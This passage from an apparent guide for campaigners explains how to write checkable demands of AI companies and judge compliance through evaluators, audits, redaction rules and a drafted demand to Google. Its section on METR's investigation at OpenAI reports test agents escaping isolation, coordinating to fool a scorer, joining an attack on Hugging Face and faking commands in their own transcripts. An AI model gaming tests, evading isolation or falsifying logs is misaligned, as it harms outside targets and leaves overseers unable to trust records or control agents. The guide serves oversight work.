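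A company that accepts very tight wording may do only what the wording requires. If a demand lists three areas to test, the company has little reason to test a fourth, even if its own staff are worried about it. A drafter can also ask the company to post the results of any other dangerous-capability tests it ran. But this could discourage the company from running extra tests, and no wording completely solves that problem.

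It seems best for a demand to be strict about what outsiders need to see and to leave the company some freedom in how it does the work. Outsiders need to see the date, the models covered, the published document and the rule for revisions. Google's engineers know better than PauseAI how to test Gemini, but they don't need the freedom to decide whether it has been released. A demand written this way can also be short, which matters because a journalist with ten minutes won't read four pages of definitions. If the definitions run long, the campaign can put them in an appendix and keep the demand itself to a few sentences.

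## Deciding in advance what will count as proof

A campaign and a company can agree on the wording of a demand and still disagree about whether the company met it. Suppose Google says that it gave the UK AI Security Institute 20 working days with a model, and the institute neither confirms nor denies it. Whether this meets the demand is much easier to decide before the campaign starts, when neither side knows which answer will suit it. A drafter needs to say what evidence will settle each part of the demand, who will produce it, and how to count evidence that is missing or that the company has blacked out.

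### How much the evidence depends on the company

Kinds of evidence differ in how much readers must trust the company, from almost completely to almost not at all. The table starts with the kind that requires the most trust.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | That the company made a claim, and when | The company may never have done what it claims |
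| Published policy | What the rules were on a given day | Staff may ignore the rules, or a private contract may undercut them |
| Published test results | What the company measured and chose to report | The company picks the tests and can drop awkward results |
| Filing under legal penalty | What the company will say when a false statement could cost it money | Lawyers write it to be safe, and the public may never see it |
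| Report by an evaluator the company pays | That somebody else looked, and what they concluded | The company sets the questions and can hire somebody else next time |
| Report by an evaluator the company doesn't control | Findings that the company would rather not publish | The evaluator may see only what the public sees |
| Staff disclosures | What happens inside, including things nobody thought to ask about | One person sees only part of the company and may hold a grudge |

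This ranks evidence by how well outsiders can check it, not by how accurate it is. Announcements are often true, and former employees can be wrong. But if an announcement is false, outsiders may have no way to find out.

Evidence from the first two rows can make a company's conduct look better than it is. The Future of Life Institute found that public reassurances from leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match how their companies did business or what they wanted from legislators. It also gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality, but noted that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which someone who read only the policy would have missed.

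A legal penalty makes lying more expensive. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. This is roughly what PauseAI had to campaign for at Google. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But reports of critical safety incidents go to a state office, and the public will see only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. A campaign that plans to rely on these audits should first find out how much of them the public will be able to read.

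The two rows on evaluators are harder to tell apart than they look, because a company can control an evaluator without paying it. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its independent assessments, but its *Featured Research* page acknowledges that companies have given it access and free use of their models. A company can also refuse to let an evaluator back in. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, as saying that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost".

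METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations and labels each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models is labeled "No company involvement". Without a company's help, an evaluator can work only on models it can already access, so it learns nothing about what happens before release.

A campaign should therefore ask who chose an evaluator, who pays it, who decides what it sees, and who can change its report. A report can still be useful when one of the answers is worrying. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. Anthropic had shared confidential material for the review, and METR still concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support that argument.

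Staff are the best source on things that leave no public record, but they can mislead without meaning to. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Over roughly the same period, the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The two figures measure different things, because researchers can get far more work done without the models improving at the same rate. A campaign that quoted only the first figure would badly overstate how much faster the models were improving.

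### Matching the proof to the action

A saved web page can prove that a company met a demand to publish something. Proving that the company guards its model weights requires someone to inspect its security from the inside, because a company could publish a page saying it guards them without doing the work.

| Action demanded | Best evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Post a whistleblowing policy | A dated copy in an internet archive | A statement that the policy exists |
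| Hold back a model | Whether a member of the public can use it | The company's label for the release |
| Let outsiders test each model before release | The testers' own statement of when they had access | Thanks to unnamed "external testers" |
| Limit who can copy the weights | A signed opinion from a firm that examined the access records | The company's description of its security |
| Don't punish staff who raise concerns | Court records, contracts and accounts from several employees | The whistleblowing policy |

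The last row is the weakest, since even the best evidence may leave the reason for a firing in dispute. The row on weights is more promising, but the firm has to state in its opinion what it did. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A campaign could ask for the same three kinds of evidence, but the reviewer, not the company, should choose which records to open and whom to interview.

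An inspection also shows only how things stood on the day. A company could tighten access to the weights a week before the firm arrived and relax it a week later. A second, unannounced visit would make this riskier, but it would be harder to get a company to agree to one.

### Compliance reviews and audits

One proposal for getting somebody inside is the third-party compliance review, in which an independent outsider assesses whether a company is following its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes the case for these and works through the practical questions:

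- who conducts the review, and when
- what information the reviewer can use
- how the reviewer judges compliance
- what the public gets to read
- how a finding of non-compliance should affect the company's development and release of models

Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews. A company that commissions a review normally chooses and pays the reviewer, so the result belongs in the fifth row of the first table unless the terms specify otherwise.

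The paper separates compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework is good enough for the risks. A company with a weak framework can easily pass a compliance review. For example, xAI's February 2025 draft applied only to future models, so a reviewer that month would have found almost nothing in it that xAI could violate.

Even so, compliance reviews seem the better choice for most campaigns. A compliance reviewer has a text to check against, whereas experts can argue for years about what is adequate. The reviewer would still have trouble with ambiguous text, such as the passage in OpenAI's framework that caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But a reviewer in place before that launch could have said how it interpreted the passage, and OpenAI would have had to respond before releasing the model rather than after.

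In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) take a broader view and envision rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices. The contributors include people from METR and Apollo Research, which already test models, and from the product-testing company UL Solutions. They know what the work involves, but some of their employers could expect to be hired for it, so they have an interest in its adoption.

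In 2023 Johnston wanted a trusted certifier that AI companies could promise to satisfy, but knew of none. In October 2026 there were still no agreed standards for independent reviews, and some experts told Reuters that the companies could end up dictating how outsiders examine them. Until such standards exist, a campaign that asks for a review has to answer the paper's questions in its demand.

### What six days inside OpenAI showed

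The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to one of the most detailed public accounts of what outsiders can learn inside an AI company. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

OpenAI had been running its agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be completed that way. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat, and about 700 joined the attack.

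In July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR later studied the agents' reasoning and concluded instead that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many were already very confident that their own task had no solution. A company trying to prevent a repeat would take different lessons from the two accounts.

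METR also learned how much depends on who picks the data. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 on the third visit, selected by searching for any agent that had used the message board. METR could then examine the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, and it found that over 90% had quickly joined in. The first set could hardly have shown this, because a search for signs of intrusion would have tended to leave out the agents that stayed away.

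METR then tested whether the new set was complete. It took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, and estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other evaluators can do the same by sampling items from one record and checking whether they appear in another.

The access stopped in several places:

- **Dates.** OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Agents had used similar message boards in training since May, and they went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but METR didn't investigate either.
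- **Questions.** METR and OpenAI agreed on seven, about what the agents did and why. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs were out of scope.
- **Data.** METR could ask for datasets but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself. It also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had over 100.
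- **Time.** There was far too much to read in six days, so METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They produced over a thousand pages and made mistakes, and one invented differences between two datasets.

METR also disclosed a less visible limit. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and it says this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it softened any of them, but any evaluator that needs an invitation will face the same pressure.

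The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but no evidence of whether OpenAI fixed the problem. If a campaign had demanded that OpenAI properly isolate its test agents by October, the campaign couldn't have used the report to prove whether OpenAI had done so.

The investigation also raised doubts about the records. At least 96 transcripts contained commands that an agent had faked, so the transcript showed one action while the agent took another. METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique but couldn't rule out subtler ones. When a demand concerns how AI agents behave, a log can't count as proof until someone has checked that the agents couldn't have altered it.

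### The promises to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Anthropic committed to bringing such evaluators in. Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". The companies and the evaluators then had to negotiate what these terms meant.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Ideas included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve whole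 reports, only to redact confidential information. Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff got company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions.

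Not every evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic has three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, though Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

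A company could meet a demand to "work with an external evaluator" by using the lowest tier, where it decides whether the report is published. Campaigners should therefore specify publication rights, which matter more than whether the evaluator gets a desk or laptop. The lowest tier may still be a reasonable place for a new evaluator to start, though it doesn't provide strong proof. SecureBio has published a pilot review under these limits, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish.

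Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, since a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It revealed things outsiders could not see, including three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. However, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this work had begun well before the September commitment and was separate from it. A strict scorer in December would therefore credit Anthropic with letting one evaluator in, but would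 still wait for a report produced under the new arrangement.

Anthropic was also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, but said its partnerships, apart from the one with METR, were at an early stage. By early December, OpenAI had apparently not announced any evaluators working inside the company under its September promise, although it said it was still committed to bringing them in. The coverage of both promises mentions no due date, so nobody can say that OpenAI is late.

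### Expert grades and yes-or-no scores

Some campaigns will want to use an existing rating instead of collecting their own proof. The best known is the AI Safety Index, in which seven volunteer experts judge companies from public documents and a survey. The summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six areas, from 10 on sharing information to four on preventing existential catastrophe. The experts grade each company from A to F in each area and give written reasons, and the Future of Life Institute averages the grades.

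The survey covers matters that public documents often leave out, such as whistleblower protections and outside testing of models. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered it for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. Their answers are useful but come with no legal penalty, so they belong near the top of the first table, among the evidence that depends most on the company.

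Wang and colleagues' study of the White House pledges used yes-or-no indicators instead. These miss differences in quality that an expert would notice, but anybody can take one of the questions, look for the document and dispute the score. Nobody can do this with an Index grade, because each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. A C could mean that all seven experts gave a C. It could also mean that three gave an A, one a C and three an F:

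(3 × 4 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 0) ÷ 7 = 2.0, which is a C

These would be very different results for a campaign, because in the second case the experts disagree about whether the company is excellent or hopeless. Wang and colleagues published how often their scorers disagreed, so readers can see which kind of result they have.

A company could also object to the panel. One of its seven members founded Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer sided with the Midas Project against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. That doesn't make her grades unfair, but OpenAI would bring it up if a campaign's verdict depended on them.

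It makes sense to use yes-or-no questions to decide whether a company has met a demand, and to use expert grades as background. If a demand needs a judgement of quality, such as whether a set of tests was serious, the campaign can name the experts at the start, say how many of them must be satisfied, and publish each one's answer with reasons.

### Silence

As with egg pledges and the White House scores, a company that publishes nothing may still have done the work. If the demand set a publication date and the company misses it, the campaign can say the company failed to publish. It should claim no more than that, or it will look foolish if the records appear a month later.

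Silence is harder to judge when the proof must come from someone else, as in the example of Google and the UK AI Security Institute. The demand can make Google responsible for getting a one-line confirmation from the institute with the dates of its access. If the institute won't confirm, Google can publish its request and the reply. If neither appears by the deadline, the campaign counts the testing as unproven and the demand as unmet. This is a little hard on a company whose tester responds slowly, but the company can make confirmation a condition of access.

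The campaign should also decide in advance what to do if a named evaluator hasn't reported by the due date. It should ask the evaluator whether the company caused the delay. If the company's contract stops the evaluator from answering, that counts against the company.

### Redactions and trade secrets

METR's reviews of Anthropic include a good example of redaction and a difficult one. In the good example, from March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Each of the five redactions had a footnote. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR checked these labels, noted that one passage held commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property, and judged that publishing the five passages wouldn't have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

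The November assessment was much harder to check. At the start of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, and a campaign worried about a race between AI companies can't easily dismiss it. But the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's word in place of Anthropic's.

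Redaction can also change how confident a conclusion sounds. In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. The private version added that "it seems plausible" the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic's best estimate was just under two and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But leaving out the doubt mattered, because in February the company had set its threshold for automated research at a doubling of the pace of progress. METR read both versions, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's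 early warning threshold.

Publishing the doubt about the estimate wouldn't have shown a rival how to build anything. So a demand can let a company leave evidence out of the public version, but require the public conclusion to be no more certain than the private one. An evaluator who has read both can confirm this in a sentence.

California's SB 53 offers a model for the rest of the rule. A company may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it has to describe what kind of thing it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A campaign can add a list, agreed at the outset, of what the company may withhold and what it may not:

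| The company may withhold | The company has to let the evaluator publish |
|---|---|
| Customer data | The evaluator's name, and who chose and paid it |
| How it designs and trains its models | What the evaluator examined, and when |
| Details that would help an attacker | What the evaluator asked to see and didn't get |
| Individual employees' names | The conclusion, and whether it rests on redacted evidence |

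Nothing in the right-hand column would help a competitor build a better model. If the company redacts any of that column, the campaign should treat the report as missing.

If a company is reluctant to trust outsiders with its secrets, evaluators can limit who sees them. METR, for example, sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that it keeps from most of its own staff (METR, 2026). It also seems fair for a company to ask for a short ban on reviewers working for a rival, provided that the ban doesn't leave a small field with nobody free to do the next review.

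The easiest way to avoid a fight over secrets is to ask the evaluator a question it can answer without revealing any. For example, a company may have good reasons not to publish how many employees can copy its model weights, but it has much less reason to stop a security firm from saying whether that number has fallen by half since the campaign began.

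## A full demand, drafted and tested

On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump, whose administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI. In the one-page accord, the companies promise, among other things, that outsiders will assess their safety controls. This promise is a good starting text for a demand because the companies have already agreed to the assessment, so a campaign only has to argue about how they will show that it happened.

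### What the companies signed

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company is to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

| Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking "in unintended ways" | Which controls, and which break-ins count as unintended |
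| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that somebody fixes any problems | Who is on the team, and how long a repair may take |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" | Who qualifies, when they start, and who reads the results |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports | What "independent" means, and whether the committee publishes anything |

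None of the four layers has a date, a requirement to publish evidence or a test of failure. The newsletter commentary *Incumbent Advantage* counts 308 words and criticizes the use of "should" throughout. However, the signatories added that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", so a company would have trouble calling the layers suggestions. When a reporter asked Trump whether the agreement was binding, he replied, "I think it's morally binding," according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

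The promise on outside assessment has the most obvious gaps. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that nobody has defined who may assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the text. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the companies also didn't choose a common auditor or testing method. They agreed to meet regularly and set standards later.

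The words "as intended" are also a problem, because the company decides what it intended. A filter designed to block only the crudest questions about nerve agents could let everything else through and still be operating as intended.

### Steps taken by December 2026

Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) appeared 11 days before the Accord, so Anthropic would probably have brought in evaluators without it.

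At OpenAI, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's own agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR published the findings on 22 October. The exercise is very close to what the signatories promised, though METR's summary doesn't connect it to the Accord. The other four companies didn't have to announce an assessor, so a company that has announced nothing may still have hired one.

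According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force that was announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due by about 1 February 2027. Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes independent evaluation, and new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. Once some auditors have been validated, a campaign could require the assessor to be one of them.

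### Four drafts

All six companies made the same promise, but a demand needs to address one company. This example uses Google because it took five months to name any of the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Approaching one company at a time also avoids adding to their legal trouble, since plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow development.

Draft 1 sets out the action and its scope:

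> Google will have an outside assessor test whether its controls stop its AI models from helping with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and from entering computer systems without permission.

These risks come from the Accord, so Google can't call them new. The draft replaces "as intended" with what the controls are supposed to stop. The draft is narrower than many experts would like. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a whole organisation, including its information security and how it makes decisions about safety. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the risks into those of the model, the surrounding systems and the company's governance. Assessing all three would take much longer, and readers would find the result harder to judge.

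Draft 2 adds the dates, with an interim report from Google:

> By 1 March 2027 Google will post the assessor's name, a list of the controls the assessor will test, and what each control should prevent. The assessor will report by 30 June 2027.

The two dates are 17 weeks apart. METR's longest recent assessment at Anthropic took 11 weeks. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's 11 February report on sabotage risk on 12 March, 29 days later. Eleven weeks of assessment and about four of writing and checking would leave Google and its assessor two weeks to spare.

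The March step also makes it harder for Google to abandon the assessment unnoticed, because once Google has named an assessor, people will ask what became of the report. A reader's comment under METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* points to a footnote in which METR acknowledges that companies could leave that exercise silently at any time.

Draft 3 adds the evidence:

> The assessor will publish the report on its own website. For each control, it will answer "worked", "failed" or "couldn't tell", and give its reasons.

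Google would meet this demand even if every answer were "failed", because having to pass would give it a strong reason to look for a lenient assessor. The campaign can base its next demand on a bad result. The assessor can answer "couldn't tell" to report that Google withheld something. According to Reuters, METR proposed similar terms in October, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

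Draft 4 closes the escape clauses with four additions:

> - The tests will cover every general-purpose model that people outside its development team can use on 1 April 2027, whatever Google calls it.
> - Google will redact only customer data, model designs, employees' names and details that would help attackers. It will not redact any verdict.
> - The assessor will own no shares in Google or its parent, Alphabet, sell them nothing else and take no pay that depends on its findings.
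> - If any of this is missing by the end of its due date, Google has failed to meet this demand.

The rule on shares follows Anthropic's criterion that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The rest of that sentence adapts a public letter that more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed on 18 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the signatories wanted evaluators to have no other "significant commercial business" with AI companies. People would argue over what counts as "significant", so the demand uses "sell them nothing else", which is stricter and clearer but still lets an assessor use an AI company's products, such as Gmail.

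### Three invented replies

Suppose Google hires a security firm in which Alphabet owns 15% of the shares. Draft 4 would allow this because it bars the assessor from owning part of Google but not Google from owning part of the assessor, a one-way criterion copied from Anthropic. The researchers' letter rules out evaluators that AI companies own, but Google could say that 15% isn't ownership. The demand should add that neither Google nor Alphabet may own shares in the assessor. Outsiders often can't look up who owns a private firm, so the campaign should ask the assessor to confirm this in writing as soon as Google names it.

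Next, suppose the report runs to 60 pages and describes the methods at length, but the results are blacked out. Google says they would help attackers. The draft covers this case because Google may redact the details of a weakness but not the verdict on a control. If the verdicts are missing on 30 June, Google has failed to meet the demand.

A less visible version of this would work, though. Google could read a draft in May and persuade the assessor to change three answers from "failed" to "couldn't tell", and the published report would have no black bars. Banning Google from seeing drafts would be unreasonable, since they may contain mistakes or secrets. The demand can instead require the assessor to list any changes made after Google saw a draft. METR did something similar after its review of Anthropic's February risk report, when it published both the original and an updated version, with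 an appendix on how they differed.

Finally, suppose Google opens a new model to the public in March under the name "Preview". It has the assessor test the controls only on older models, arguing that a preview isn't a real release. The draft still covers the new model, whatever its name, because people outside the development team can use it. Even the Accord's wording would help, because its controls apply in both training and deployment, and a model in public use must be in one or the other.

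A model released on 2 April would escape the demand. A later date would narrow this gap, but no assessor can properly test a model that appears in the last week of June. It seems better to leave the gap, because Google could exploit it on purpose only by holding back its newest model while its rivals released theirs, and the campaign can cover later models the following year.

Google would still choose the assessor. The campaign could name METR instead, but METR may have no staff to spare, and Google could object to its links with Anthropic, a rival. Some critics, among them the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt that METR is independent, pointing to its connections with people who invest in Anthropic or work there. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it.

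### The final text

This demand is this reference's own illustration, and no campaign has sent it to Google.

> On 29 September 2026 Google promised independent assessments of its AI safety controls. We ask Google to do five things. (1) By 1 March 2027, post the assessor's name and a list of the controls it will test, saying what each should prevent. The list must include controls against cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models entering computer systems without permission. (2) Have the assessor test the listed controls on every general-purpose model that people outside its development team can use on 1 April 2027, whatever Google calls it. (3) Have the assessor publish its report on its own website by 30 June 2027. For each control, the assessor must answer "worked", "failed" or "couldn't tell", give reasons, and list any changes made after Google saw a draft. (4) Limit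 redactions to customer data, model designs, employees' names and details that would help attackers, and never redact a verdict. (5) Choose an assessor that owns no shares in Google or its parent, Alphabet, sells them nothing else and takes no pay that depends on its findings. Neither company may own shares in the assessor. If any of this is missing when its due date ends, Google has not met this demand.

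The last line holds Google responsible for a slow assessor, so Google should write the June date into the contract.

### From sending to verdict day

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The campaign saves copies of the Accord, Google's safety framework and anything Google has published about outside assessors |
| 11 January | It sends Google the demand and the rules for judging it |
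| 25 January | It publishes the demand, with Google's reply if there is one |
| About 1 February | The federal task force is due to report, so journalists may be looking for stories on oversight |
| 1 March | Google's first due date. The campaign asks the assessor to confirm its appointment and who owns it |
| 1 April | The campaign records which Google models the public can use |
| 17 May | It asks the assessor whether it has the access it needs and expects to finish on time |
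| 30 June | The report is due |
| 1 July | Verdict day. The campaign saves the assessor's page and announces the result |

Google has seven weeks to find an assessor and about 24 weeks in total. If it says in January that this is too little time, the campaign can still move a date before publishing the demand. Changing a date after publication would make the campaign look as flexible as the companies it criticises.

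On 1 April the campaign can list only the models open to the public, so the assessor will have to list the ones that only Google's staff can use.

### What compliance would ask of Google

The three-week test at OpenAI gives a rough basis for an estimate:

- two people for three weeks on one monitoring system: 6 person-weeks
- four areas at Google (cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, unauthorised access): 4 × 6 = 24
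- doubled, for testing several models and writing the report: 48
- the same again from Google staff who arrange access and answer questions: 96

That is about two years of one person's work. If a year of a specialist's time costs $500,000, which is a guess, the total is around $1 million. By comparison, Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in its evaluation work with Accenture, or $200 million a year. The doubling is also a guess, and Google may have far more models in use than the estimate assumes. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, Google could easily afford it.

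Google is more likely to object to the verdicts. Publishing that a filter against biological weapons "failed" would show attackers where to look, even without the details. Google would see the draft some weeks before publication, so it could repair the worst problems, and the assessor could add that it had tested the repairs. METR set a precedent when it told the public that OpenAI's monitoring system had weaknesses.

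Finding qualified people may be harder than paying them. Doing 48 person-weeks of work in 11 weeks takes four or five assessors. If all six signatories accepted the same dates, they would need about 26 at once, and METR has only six people working at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues say their proposals depend partly on rapid growth in the number of auditors. A campaign sending this demand to several companies should therefore give them different dates.

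Desai warns that expensive assurance could shut smaller developers out of the market, and *Incumbent Advantage* suggests that the big companies would welcome that if the Accord became law. This demand covers only Google, so it costs start-ups nothing. A campaign that adapts it for a small company should cut the number of controls first and keep the rules on publication.

### Checklist

**The action**

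- [ ] Does the demand name one company that can do this by itself?
- [ ] Could a journalist tell within ten minutes whether the company has done it?
- [ ] Does it go beyond what the company already does?
- [ ] Does it define what it covers by who can use the product, whatever the company calls it?

**The dates**

- [ ] Is each due date a calendar date? If a capability starts the obligation, is there a backstop date?
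- [ ] Is the first public step due within two months?
- [ ] Has somebody who has done similar work said that the time is enough?

**The proof**

- [ ] Who publishes the evidence, and where?
- [ ] Have you checked for shares, other business and pay in both directions between the company and the assessor?
- [ ] Have you listed what the company may redact and what it may not?
- [ ] Have you said how you will count silence, a late report or a withdrawn pledge?

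**Before sending**

- [ ] Have you removed "should", "may", "as appropriate", "significant" and "where feasible"?
- [ ] Has a colleague who didn't help with the draft written the laziest reply that would satisfy it?
- [ ] Have you saved dated copies of the company's current policies and promises?
- [ ] Have you decided what you will say in public if the company does everything you asked?

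## Reaching a verdict on the deadline and acting on it

If a campaign waits until after the deadline to decide what counts as success or failure, it may call a small shortfall a betrayal, or call a half-kept promise a victory because its supporters want one. It can avoid both mistakes by defining the possible verdicts, and its response to each, before it sends the demand.

### Six verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies | Response |
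|---|---|---|
| Met | All the agreed evidence was public by the end of the due date | Announce it as loudly as a failure and end the campaign on this demand |
| Partly met | The company finished at least one numbered part on time and missed another | Credit the finished part and ask for a date for the rest |
| Late | The company finished everything after the due date | Record how many days late and end the campaign on this demand |
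| Not shown | The agreed evidence is missing, but the company may have acted | Say only that the evidence is missing and ask for it again, with a date |
| Broken | The company clearly didn't act, or says that it won't | Take the case to customers, staff and legislators |
| Withdrawn | The company removed or weakened its pledge | Publish the old and new wording side by side, then respond as for "broken" |

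Only "met" counts as fulfilling the demand. The other five verdicts describe different failures, so that a company that finished a week late isn't treated the same as one that never started.

The verdicts "not shown" and "broken" are the easiest to confuse. A company that promised to publish something and didn't has broken its promise, but a company that promised security work and published no report may still have done the work, so that verdict is "not shown." "Broken" also implies a promise, so a campaign should say "not met" when the company never agreed to the demand.

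The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) already distinguishes laggards that have reported nothing from those that have removed their cage-free policies. The first group would count as "not shown" here and the second as "withdrawn". The UK restaurants that left the chicken pledge before its due date would also count as "withdrawn".

A verdict can change after the deadline. xAI promised to update its draft framework within three months. The promise counted as broken when that date passed, and as late once the company published the update. The campaign should keep its first verdict online with its date and add the new one below it.

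Some cases will still be borderline. The Open Wing Alliance called Lagardère Travel Retail's switch to cage-free eggs "a major global victory for animals", although the company had used credits for part of its Asian supply. A campaign whose demand ruled out credits would have to call the same result "partly met".

### Asking for a reply and correcting mistakes

In the invented Google example, the report is due on 30 June 2027 and the campaign announces its verdict the next day. On 23 June, the campaign could write to Google saying what it has found so far, which verdict it will announce if nothing changes, and where it plans to look. The most useful question to ask is "What is the web address of the document?", because a company can't answer it with a general statement about its values.

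A company's promise to publish evidence later doesn't show that it has met a demand, so a campaign can quote the promise in full, with its date, and leave the verdict unchanged. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) handled such a promise well. It reported Google's statement that more safety information was "forthcoming", then added that Google had first said so a week earlier and had published no model card since.

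Campaigns will also make mistakes. On 29 August 2025 TIME wrote that xAI had yet to release any safety report for its Grok 4 model, but xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. The card may have gone online later than that, so TIME may have been right when its reporter checked. A campaign that repeated the claim in a verdict would still have had to look into the discrepancy.

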